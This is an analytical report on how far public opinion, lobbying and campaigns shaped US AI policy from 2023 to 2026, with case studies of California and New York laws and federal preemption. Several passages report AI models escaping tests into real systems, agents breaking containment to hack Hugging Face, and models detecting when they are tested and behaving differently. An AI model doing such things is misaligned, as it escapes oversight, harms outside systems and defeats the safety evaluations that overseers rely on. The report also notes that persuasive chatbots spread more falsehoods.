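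Governments that do act will probably start with the parts of AI that people notice, such as electricity bills or what chatbots tell children. A law on frontier models is likely to be weakest in the parts only specialists read, such as the definition of a covered model, the exemptions, the rules on who sees test results, and the enforcement budget. A senator can truthfully tell voters that she supported AI safety while a committee exempts most of the industry.

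Big changes will probably come in bursts, after an accident or scandal has drawn public attention to the subject. Legislators who ignored the majority for years may then pass a bill within months, and might go further than people want. But agencies usually need longer than that to write the detailed rules. If public attention has moved on by then, the companies will again be dealing with people who defer to them. A well-publicized law would make attention fade faster by persuading voters that the problem is solved. Relying on accidents to prompt action is also a poor plan when the first one could be very bad, and politicians may get little credit for preventing it.

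The predictions are weaker if the industry is divided. The managers Culpepper studied mostly wanted the same thing, but by September 2026 some leaders of frontier AI companies were calling for a slowdown. A legislator who hears different advice from different companies can't defer to the industry, and some firms may want rules that bind their rivals.

A strict AI licensing law that passed over united industry opposition, while few voters were choosing candidates based on AI policy, would be strong evidence against the quiet-politics account. So would years of government inaction after AI had become one of the main issues in elections.

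## What part do campaign groups and AI companies play?

Few voters will read a test report on an AI model or speak to a senator. Most voters learn about AI from companies, journalists and campaigners, and legislators hear what voters supposedly want from many of the same people. These go-betweens choose what to pass on, and several have a large stake in what voters or legislators conclude.

### Where voters get their information

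Much of the public's information about AI safety comes from the companies. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that in summer 2026, within about a week of each other, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some of their models had escaped from tests and entered real computer systems without permission. Outsiders may notice when a model breaks into their systems, but if an escape stays inside the company, only the company can report it.

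Companies also publish safety reports with most new frontier models. They choose most of the tests, run them and write up the results themselves. The reports do include embarrassing findings, so they are more than advertising, but readers can't tell what has been left out.

Outside evaluators such as the research non-profit METR and the UK government's AI Security Institute test some models before release. They usually need the company's permission, which gives them a reason to stay on good terms with it.

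Public records of AI incidents mostly reorganize what the press has already found. The OECD, a group of rich countries, runs one such monitor, and the summary in its entry *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026) is labeled as AI-generated. A serious incident that no reporter hears about is unlikely to appear there. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, goes further by requiring developers to report serious safety incidents to a state office. As signed, it gives the public only an anonymized yearly summary, starting in 2027.

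Investors have better legal protection than voters because a company that misleads investors about its risks when it sells shares can face lawsuits. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic's leaked prospectus included a warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But lawyers put almost every conceivable risk into a prospectus, so the warning is weak evidence of how likely the company thinks a catastrophe is.

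Voters have good reason to discount a company's claim that its own product is safe, but a company's warning that its product is dangerous is harder to judge. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (Axios, 2026) reports that critics think OpenAI and Anthropic exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and to invite rules that would favor them over smaller rivals. Against this, the article says that dozens of people inside the companies have sounded increasingly worried in private. Employees who give up money to speak are easier to believe than either the companies or their critics.

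### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, the last four months at Anthropic. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). He also wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

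Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's alignment science team, which works on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at over 10%.

Coxon gave up a good deal of money by leaving two months before his Anthropic stock would have vested, though he kept his shares in OpenAI. He is usually called a whistleblower, as in Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), but he revealed no secret document or hidden accident. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that he feared what pressure to race would do later. Voters therefore learned something useful about what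 some of the people building AI believe, but inspectors cannot check those beliefs.

He said that models now detect when they are being tested and reason about it. This claim bears on everything else voters hear about AI safety, because if a model behaves better in tests than in use, even an honest safety report will be too reassuring.

Three weeks later, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. This disclosure was easier to check, because an investigator could establish who received the warnings and what they did next.

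Coxon's argument was not new, but his audience was far larger than that of earlier dissenters. Fortune (2026) compares the views of three resignation posts on X:

| Who resigned | When | Views |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, OpenAI | May 2024 | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic | February 2026 | About 1 million in 48 hours |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic | September 2026 | Over 100 million within days |

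A view is one appearance on one screen anywhere in the world, so the number of American voters who read the post was much smaller than the view count. The summer's escapes had probably prepared readers for it. Sharma's warning came seven months earlier, before the escapes, and drew about a hundredth of the attention.

Alarm about AI did not spread evenly across political groups. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious in a poll from September 18 to 21. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* finds that the share of liberals with that worry rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% three years later, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Much of the increase among liberals may have come before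 September. Still, conservatives were about as worried as in 2023, so whatever they had heard since then had little effect.

### What governments did next

Dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, called for urgent action within three days. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) lists proposals ranging from a compulsory "kill switch" to a ban on superintelligence. But the House had only four working days left before the election, and its Republican leaders planned to use floor time for a narrow bill about data centers. One senior Democrat said anonymously that extreme predictions usually undermine a person's credibility.

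The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits Coxon's resignation post with bringing Republican senators Ted Cruz and John Thune together with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar behind a bill that would let federal regulators demand safety tests and block models that create a catastrophic risk. Cruz had spent the previous year trying to stop states from regulating AI. Senators rarely agree on a bill like that in four days, so they had probably started before Coxon resigned, and the uproar gave them a good moment to announce it.

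President Trump at first largely dismissed the concerns as fearmongering (Hallas, 2026, *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate*). On September 29 he brought industry leaders to the White House, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord. It commits each company to four layers of checks, including supervision by an independent board and outside evaluation. Trump called it "morally binding". Basu points out that the accord made self-regulation the official American response to that year's safety failures.

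The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reports that Coxon was due to testify on October 5 alongside AI companies, while the city council was considering a package of AI bills. In mid-October the Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, but that investigation had begun in the summer, so it can't be counted as a result of his resignation.

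A single post could put AI safety on the agenda of Congress, the White House and a city council within a month. The accord that followed in Washington relies on the companies to enforce their own compliance.

### Letters, marches, sermons and strikes

Organized campaigns also put pressure on government, though the number of people who support them varies widely. Open letters are the easiest kind to run. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published one calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #65* reported more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates, religious leaders, and politicians from the left and right. The institute's 2023 letter had asked for a six-month pause in training the largest models, but no leading company paused. Much of the institute's money comes from one gift of cryptocurrency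 by Vitalik Buterin, a founder of Ethereum, worth about $665 million on paper in 2021.

Open letters can also contradict each other. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* describes two from summer 2026, one defending openly released models and the other asking for control over the pace of AI development. It also covers nationwide protests against data centers in July.

Marches about AI safety itself have been small. *One year of PauseAI UK* reports that, as of a year earlier, the group's largest protest had drawn fewer than 50 people. Since then, the group says, its director, deputy and volunteers have co-organized the largest AI protest in the world and gathered 63 politicians' signatures on a letter.

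Protests can change votes. In *Do Political Protests Matter?* (2013), Madestam, Shoag and colleagues compared American districts where it rained on the day of the Tea Party protests in April 2009 with districts where it stayed dry. Dry districts had bigger protests. They then cast more Republican votes in 2010, and their representatives voted more conservatively. Nobody seems to have done a comparable study of AI protests.

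Religious leaders reach people who don't follow technology news. In 2026, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter covered the pope's comments on AI in an encyclical, a formal letter to the Catholic Church. The encyclical's effect on Catholics' opinions and on legislators is unknown.

Unions have large memberships and can act without waiting for government. The AFL-CIO, the main American federation, represents nearly 15 million workers. Hollywood's writers struck for 148 days in 2023 and won contract limits on studios' use of AI. Unions have found it harder to get results through politics. The Teamsters, who represent truck drivers, helped get bills through California's legislature in 2023 and 2024 that would have required a human in heavy self-driving trucks, but the governor vetoed both. Unions mostly ask for job protection, so they represent public concern about jobs better than the public's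 wish for testing of frontier models.

### ControlAI and the UK Parliament

The best figures on what a single AI safety campaign has achieved are for ControlAI, a non-profit that warns of extinction from superintelligence. Its *Campaign Statement* says that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI. According to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, 125 parliamentarians had signed by May 5, 2026, after more than 160 meetings, almost all of which ControlAI got by contacting parliamentarians cold. Of the signatories, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, so about 7% of MPs had signed. The others belonged to devolved legislatures.

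Ordinary voters contributed little to that total. The about 50,000 people in the UK on ControlAI's mailing list sent over 10,000 emails. The same assessment estimates that the emails alone won 5 to 10 signatures, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails, compared with roughly three for every four meetings. Emails may also have made politicians more willing to accept a meeting. But most of the campaign consisted of specialists persuading legislators in person, which is closer to lobbying than to passing on constituents' views.

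An MP who signs has therefore learned little about whether voters would punish her for refusing. ControlAI may still represent the British public accurately, since the public strongly preferred safety to innovation in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment.

A politician also risks almost nothing by signing. ControlAI (2026) says its work led to two debates in the House of Lords and a series of hearings in Canada's Parliament, and that it had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 US congressional offices by March 2026. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill against superintelligence that ControlAI drafted, but bills from individual members very rarely become law (Pinsent Masons, *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*). ControlAI says just over 10 MPs supported an amendment it advised on, which would let ministers shut down data centers in an emergency.

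These effects are on what Parliament discusses. Digital Watch's *UK lawmakers push for binding rules on advanced AI* reports that when more than 100 parliamentarians asked for binding rules in December 2025, the government answered that existing rules were sufficient. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) describes how the campaign continued in the Lords under Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP.

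Particle News' *More than 100 UK lawmakers urge binding controls on frontier AI* names Jaan Tallinn as a backer of the campaign. Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, also led Anthropic's first large funding round, so safety campaigners and AI companies are not entirely separate groups.

Research on other subjects suggests that messages from constituents can matter more than they did here. Bergan and Cole, in *Call Your Legislator* (2015), arranged for citizens to phone randomly chosen Michigan legislators about an anti-bullying bill. The calls raised the chance of a supportive vote by about 12 percentage points. However, this was a state bill that came to a vote, and no rich industry opposed it.

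### Industry lobbying

AI companies can afford far more staff than campaign groups can. Issue One (2026), which campaigns against the influence of money in politics, found that Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI paid 324 lobbyists in Washington in the second quarter of 2026, or about three for every five members of Congress.

Lobbying spending is rising quickly as well. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, the most of any big technology firm (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026). POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) puts OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together at about $7.5 million for the quarter, 61% more than a year before.

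Lobbying totals vary with how spending is counted. POGO's percentages imply that the three companies spent about $6.1 million in the second quarter, while the figures in The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026) add up to $4.4 million. POGO may have included fees that outside lobbying firms report separately. *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* (Oprysko, 2026) reports $53 million in AI-related lobbying revenue nationwide for the first quarter, up 36% from a year earlier, but that total covers copyright and data centers as well as safety.

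Both sides of the debate over AI regulation have money. POGO notes that some companies favor more oversight, and Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) lists safety standards among the subjects on which Anthropic lobbied. Safety groups have wealthy donors, and both sides paid for super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI Action, therefore exaggerated when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

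Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues followed 98 issues in Washington for *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009) and found that the side with more resources won only slightly more often. Most of the time policy didn't change, which would be enough for AI companies that want no new rules. These companies could also spend much more if they felt threatened. The roughly $2 million that Anthropic spent in the second quarter is about a millionth of the valuation its prospectus suggested.

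The companies' lobbyists probably matter most in the quiet, technical decisions that Culpepper studied, such as how a bill defines the models it covers.

### Forged support

Legislators and officials who receive thousands of messages also have to know whether real people sent them. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million public comments on repealing net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing particular websites. New York's attorney general concluded in *Fake Comments* (2021) that nearly 18 million of them were fake.

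Fake comments came from both sides. Broadband companies funded a $4.2 million campaign for repeal, and the marketing firms they hired produced more than 8.5 million comments under real people's names without their consent. The investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies knew of the fraud. On the other side, a 19-year-old college student used software to submit over 7.7 million comments under invented names.

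For *Filtering Out the Bots* (2018), Ryan Singel of Stanford removed form letters and likely fakes from the comments. Of the about 800,000 unique comments that remained, 99.7% opposed repeal. The commission repealed the rules anyway. Its chairman had announced that plan before the comments arrived, so the forgeries probably didn't decide the outcome, but they made genuine opposition easier to ignore.

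The forgers of 2017 used templates, which let researchers catch many of them, but AI can write each message differently. In *The Potential Impact of Emerging Technologies on Democratic Representation*, Kreps and Kriner (2023) sent about 32,000 emails to more than 7,000 state legislators. Students wrote some of the emails, and GPT-3, a much weaker model than those of 2026, wrote the rest. The legislators' offices answered about 17% of the human-written emails and 15% of the machine-written ones. If offices start to distrust all mail from strangers, real constituents will lose influence even where nobody is sending fake messages.

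### Persuasion by chatbot

AI can also change voters' beliefs, and two large studies from December 2025 measured by how much. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, had British adults talk with one of 19 models that argued for a position on a political issue. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, in *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, had people talk with a model that supported a candidate in a coming election. Both studies assigned the conversations at random and asked people to rate their views from 0 to 100 before and after talking with the model.

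| Study | Participants | Subject | Average shift in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, UK | 76,977 | 707 political issues | About 9 to 12 for leading models |
| Lin and colleagues, US | 2,306 | Harris or Trump, 2024 | 3.9 toward Harris among Trump supporters; 1.5 toward Trump among Harris supporters |
| Lin and colleagues, Canada and Poland | 1,530 and 2,118 | 2025 national elections | About 10 among opposing voters |

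The American effect was about four times that of a typical campaign advertisement in earlier studies. In the British study, over a third of the shift remained a month later. A model with the most persuasive combination of training and instructions moved people by about 16 points.

The models persuaded people mainly by making many factual claims. Tailoring the argument to the person added less than a point. Methods that made a model more persuasive also tended to make it less accurate, so the most persuasive conversations often contained more false statements.

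Participants had agreed to take part, and most stayed to the end. Campaigns would struggle to get undecided voters to spend nine minutes arguing with a chatbot, so effects in a real election would be much smaller unless people chose to consult a slanted chatbot themselves. In AP-NORC's September 2026 survey, 21% of adults said they had used AI, or planned to use it, to learn about a candidate or ballot issue.

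### Have AI systems changed opinion about AI policy?

A company whose chatbot talks to hundreds of millions of people could, in principle, sway their views on laws that would regulate it. The persuasion experiments don't show that this has happened, because researchers told the models to argue for one side.

To test whether chatbots change their users' views on AI regulation, researchers would first ask each company's models about pending AI bills, in many wordings, and check whether the answers favored the company's position. They would then need an experiment that randomly assigned some people to use an ordinary chatbot for several weeks and others not to, and compared the two groups' views on AI regulation afterward. A change in opinion among one chatbot's users just after an update, but not among users of its rivals, would also be evidence. Comparing users with non-users without random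 assignment would mislead, because people who like AI are more likely to use it.

No published study appears to have found any of these effects. The nearest result comes from *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), in which Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had secretly set to favor one side, and these people's own opinions afterwards leaned that way. The topic was a technology and its effects, not AI law.

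Trends in public opinion give little reason to suspect that chatbots have won people over to AI companies' side. As AI use spread, liberals became much more worried about AI and conservatives became no less worried. But both groups might have worried more or less without chatbots. The best place to look for an effect would be the companies' records of conversations, which outside researchers mostly can't see.

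## Did public opinion shape US AI policy from 2023 to 2026?

In October 2023, President Biden ordered the developers of the largest AI models to report their safety test results to the federal government. Public demand for AI regulation grew over roughly the next year, but President Trump repealed Biden's order in January 2025, on the first day of his second term. The Republican platform had promised the repeal, so he could claim a mandate for it, but few people had based their vote on AI.

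Some later decisions fit majority opinion better, but that doesn't show that public opinion caused them. A legislator may back a testing bill because she shares the public's worry, and might have backed it even if polls had shown that most people opposed it. A campaign group may have persuaded both her and the public, or news of a model escaping from a test may have alarmed them both. Comparing decisions helps a little, because if most people wanted safety rules both when one bill failed and when a similar one passed, something else must explain the difference.

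### California rejects one bill and passes another

California's SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener, would have made developers of the most expensive AI models adopt safety protocols, conduct audits and certify that they were complying. The attorney general could have sued violators. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

Polls put support for SB 1047 anywhere from 28% to 80%. Economic Security Project Action, which co-sponsored the bill, reported 80% support among registered voters nationwide in *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024). In *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*, Rosenblatt (2024) reported 28% support and 46% opposition among likely California voters. His question included a warning that small startups could face tens of millions of dollars in fines for disobeying "state bureaucrats",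 but no argument in favor of the bill.

Two other polls of likely California voters are more trustworthy. USC's *State poll* (2024), which academics ran, found 57% for the bill and 15% against, so more than a quarter took neither side. *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* found 62% for and 25% against. The AI Policy Institute wrote its questions with Dean Ball, a researcher who was skeptical of regulating AI.

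Support in the joint poll looked weaker as respondents learned more about the dispute. Supporters led by 37 points on the first question, 26 points when pollsters asked whose arguments people agreed with more, and 15 points when they named prominent people and groups on each side. The questions differed, so persuasion may not explain the whole drop. But the named opponents included Nancy Pelosi, a leading California Democrat, and her opposition probably swayed some Democrats.

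The legislature moved slightly away from majority opinion. The state senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May, according to IRIS Merlin, a European database of media law. In August, on the industry's advice, Wiener dropped a proposed state division for frontier models and the penalty for perjury. The senate then passed the weaker version by 30 votes to 9. Since the yes votes fell by only two, most of the new opponents had probably not voted the first time.

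Powerful people and groups lobbied Newsom for and against the bill. Eight of California's members of Congress took the unusual step of intervening on a state bill, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). OpenAI urged Newsom not to sign it, while more than a hundred Hollywood figures supported it (Fortune, 2024).

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that the bill regulated models based on their size and cost rather than the danger of their use, and that it could give the public "a false sense of security". He did not mention polls, but he noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. A co-sponsor of the bill, quoted in a press release from Senator Scott Wiener, blamed the veto on the "deep pocketed tech industry". Both explanations may be true. The message can't settle the question because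 a governor would not admit in it to giving in to lobbyists.

Voters had little power over Newsom. Term limits barred him from running for governor again, and the bill's 48 votes in the Assembly were six short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. The USC poll came out on September 30, the day after he decided.

Newsom signed a different bill by Wiener, SB 53, exactly one year after the veto. It makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. A California State Assembly analysis describes it as much narrower than SB 1047 and "very light-touch". Wiener had expanded it in July 2025, based on the advice of an expert group Newsom convened after the veto (Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*).

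The industry was now divided. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* reports that Anthropic endorsed the bill and Meta called it a positive step, while TechNet and the state chamber of commerce opposed it. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reports that critics made their case mostly in Wiener's office, not in newspapers. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had signed a European code or a federal safety agreement. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lobbying weakened the bill's safety and liability provisions.

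Public opinion in 2025 only partly matched SB 53. *Carnegie California AI Survey* (Klaus, Baldassare et al., 2025) polled 1,601 adults that summer and found that 79% supported whistleblower protection and 53% strongly agreed that safety should come before innovation. But respondents wanted government to require safety testing of the most advanced systems, testing that the law leaves largely to the companies. Only 38% listed AI-assisted chemical, biological or radiological weapons among their biggest worries, compared with 72% for privacy. A legislature following the polls would probably not have started with catastrophic risks.

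Most Californians favored AI safety rules in both 2024 and 2025, so public opinion can't explain why Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in the first year and signed SB 53 in the second. Better explanations are that SB 53 was weaker and had the support of his own experts and some developers. Public opinion may help explain why he returned to the subject, since many people expected him to run for president, but there is no direct evidence that it influenced him.

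SB 53 was in force by 2026, but *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) reports that officials were still working out how detailed companies' plans must be and how to sort incident reports. In the law's first prominent test, OpenAI's agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, but the state said the incident fell below the law's reporting threshold, Pho reports. Few voters would have noticed that threshold when Newsom signed the bill, and Culpepper's account of quiet politics predicts that business does best on details like this.

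California may go further. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) describes a proposal to slow AI development itself, which would be much closer to what people who say AI is moving "too fast" might want.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. As passed, it barred companies from releasing unsafe models. *NEW POLL* (Shelter, 2025) reports that 84% of the state's registered voters supported the bill, 8% opposed it, and 64% would be more likely to vote for a candidate who backed it. The 64% figure is weak evidence of how people would vote, because those who have just endorsed a bill are likely to say they would favor its backers. The article is sponsored content by the pollster, who has long worked for Democrats in the state Assembly.

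Governor Kathy Hochul responded by proposing to replace nearly the whole text with that of SB 53. She argued that the original imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The sponsors won some concessions, including a requirement that companies report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and a new state office to oversee the companies. But the law dropped the ban on releasing unsafe models, and it now used revenue instead of computing cost to decide which companies it covered. That change may leave out well-funded developers with little revenue.

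Hochul signed the bill in December 2025. Axios covered the signing in *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025), and City & State covered it in *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). A voter who saw only the Axios headline could easily have thought the majority had got what it wanted. Unlike Newsom, Hochul would soon face the voters again, but she could campaign on having signed an AI safety law whatever it contained.

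The final version takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The law's heaviest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, less than 0.2% of such a developer's annual revenue. Losing control of a model counts as a reportable incident only if someone is hurt or killed, so New York might not learn of a hack like the one on Hugging Face either. The state's first report on incidents, with details anonymized, is due in 2028.

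The sponsors did not credit public opinion for the result. Gounardes, the state senator behind the bill, told City & State that legislators had "fought back" against an industry trying to write its own rules. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025) presents the law as a win despite millions in lobbying. Legislators who negotiate a law tend to remember the negotiation, so their accounts don't rule out a role for voters. Strong polls may have made it hard for Hochul to veto the bill, though they evidently didn't stop her from rewriting it.

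### Comments on the AI Action Plan

In February 2025, the Trump administration asked for public comments on a planned national AI strategy. It received more than 10,000, many from writers and artists who objected to companies training models on their work without permission. The AI Action Plan, published that July, doesn't mention copyright.

Companies got more of what they wanted. OpenAI had asked for relief from state AI laws, and under the plan, federal agencies were to consider a state's AI rules when allocating certain funds. Safety campaigners also got something, as the plan called for government testing of frontier models for national security risks and for research into how models work. But its main aim was to speed up AI development by removing regulation, while most Americans told pollsters they wanted strict regulation.

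The comments are a poor measure of public opinion because the people who sent them chose to do so, and artists had an unusually strong reason to. They also came too late to affect the plan's purpose, because Trump had signed an order in January that made American dominance in AI the goal and asked for a plan to achieve it. The comments could still have changed particular measures, and comparing their specific requests with the final text might show that some did. Until someone makes that comparison, the plan is better evidence of what the administration already wanted than of the comments' influence.

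### The Senate's 99 to 1 vote

In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision.

This was the clearest match between federal policy and majority opinion in these years. Polls that June found that voters of both parties heavily opposed blocking state laws, though opinion on preemption varies a lot with the wording of the question. But few voters had heard of the moratorium. The opposition senators heard came from state attorneys general, state legislators, children's groups and 17 Republican governors, all of whom had their own reasons to defend state power.

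The margin also overstates how much senators agreed. Ted Cruz, who led the push for the moratorium in the Senate, had negotiated a five-year version with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee. Blackburn then abandoned the deal, saying it did not do enough to protect children and creative artists. Without a deal, Cruz joined nearly every other senator in voting to remove the moratorium. The July vote had not changed Republican leaders' minds, since they tried to add a similar measure to a defense bill that autumn.

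Blackburn's reversal is some of the best evidence that political pressure changed a vote. Tennessee's music industry cares a great deal about AI imitations of singers, and the state had passed a law against them in 2024. Her stated reasons fit pressure from an organized local interest better than pressure from a national majority. Republican Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene admitted that she had not known about the moratorium when she voted for the bill and said she would otherwise have voted no. Her admission is more believable than most politicians' accounts of their votes because she had little to gain from it. It also shows that a member of Congress can vote against majority opinion without knowing it.

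### Overriding state laws without Congress

The defense bill went ahead without the moratorium, and on December 11, 2025, Trump issued an executive order instead. DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports that the order told federal agencies to challenge state laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) adds that the order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws, and that it cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" ones.

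In most polls around that time, more people favored leaving states free to act than opposed it, but a TechNet poll with different wording found the opposite. Trump's order therefore probably went against majority opinion, though the evidence was less clear than either side claimed. Nothing suggests that Trump was responding to voters. Much of the AI industry had sought this outcome, and he had long argued that 50 sets of rules would help China.

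A president can't cancel a state law by executive order. Alan Butler, who leads the privacy group EPIC, has made this point against each federal attempt. The order was still in force in late November 2026, but neither the task force nor the agencies had won a court ruling that overrode a state AI law.

A federal lawsuit may have led Colorado to weaken its 2024 law against discrimination by AI systems that make important decisions about people. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over the law. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a weaker one based mainly on notices to consumers, according to Broadband Breakfast. But Governor Jared Polis had expressed doubts about the original law when he signed it, and the legislature had already delayed it once, so Colorado might well have weakened it without the federal lawsuit.

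### Preemption in 2026

On March 20, 2026, the White House asked Congress to write the national standard into law. In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years and required audits of the leading developers twice a year. Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) describes the draft as an attempt to write existing federal programs into law and spread AI governance widely across government. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*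 (2026).

The two sponsors' narrower FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding duties for AI developers on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, but would leave most other state law alone. On November 19, Trahan proposed letting states keep any law that protects people more than the federal one. Congress had not passed any version by early December.

Trahan's position moved toward majority opinion two weeks after Democrats won control of Congress. Public opinion itself had hardly changed, and polls had shown opposition to blocking state laws since the summer of 2025. *Democrats win Congress* (Rijo, 2026) says the election ended Republicans' chances of passing preemption for at least two years, though Trump keeps his veto and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. Voters helped cause Trahan's shift, but mostly through votes they cast for other reasons.

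Public concern seems to have had a clearer effect on the exceptions to preemption. Blackburn's compromise included an exception for state laws on children's safety. In his December order, Trump told officials not to seek preemption of child safety laws, and the FRONTIER Act also keeps protections for minors. Supporters of preemption evidently judged that blocking child safety laws would be too unpopular. They were less cautious about state laws on frontier models, which are less familiar to voters. Parents' groups had lobbied hard, so the exceptions may reflect organized pressure as much as public opinion.

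### The Federal Trade Commission

In summer 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began investigating whether Anthropic and OpenAI had broken consumer protection law. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) that in late October the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and people at other AI companies.

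Most Americans would probably welcome an investigation of AI safety incidents, although no well-known poll seems to have asked about this one. The investigation began before Coxon resigned, so that summer's disclosures that models had escaped from tests are a more likely cause than the outcry over his post. The agency may also have received complaints or political instructions that aren't public.

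The same agency was also working against state AI laws. On July 1, its commissioners voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a draft statement under which federal law would override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflicted, Broadband Breakfast reports. Both actions together are hard to explain as responses to public opinion. They fit better with an administration that wanted federal officials rather than states to decide how to deal with AI companies.

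### The decisions side by side

"Match" in the table compares each decision with what most people appeared to want at the time. The salience ratings are rough because pollsters rarely measured how much voters cared about a particular bill.

| Decision | Status in early December 2026 | Match with majority opinion | Salience at the time | Rival explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California vetoes SB 1047, Sept. 2024 | Never became law | No | Low | Lobbying; opposition from members of Congress; Newsom's objections to the text |
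| Trump repeals Biden's AI order, Jan. 2025 | Repealed | No | Low | Party platform; industry wishes |
| Senate removes moratorium, July 2025 | Moratorium never became law | Yes | Low among voters, high among state officials | Governors; music and children's groups; a failed deal |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Published policy | Mostly no | Low | Goals set in January; company requests |
| California signs SB 53, Sept. 2025 | In force | Partly | Low | Weaker text; governor's expert group; a divided industry |
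| Trump's order against state laws, Dec. 2025 | In force, no court ruling against a state law | Probably no | Low | President's own aims; industry wishes; refusal by Congress |
| New York signs RAISE Act, Dec. 2025 | Amended, takes effect Jan. 1, 2027 | Partly | Low | Sponsors' bargaining; California's example |
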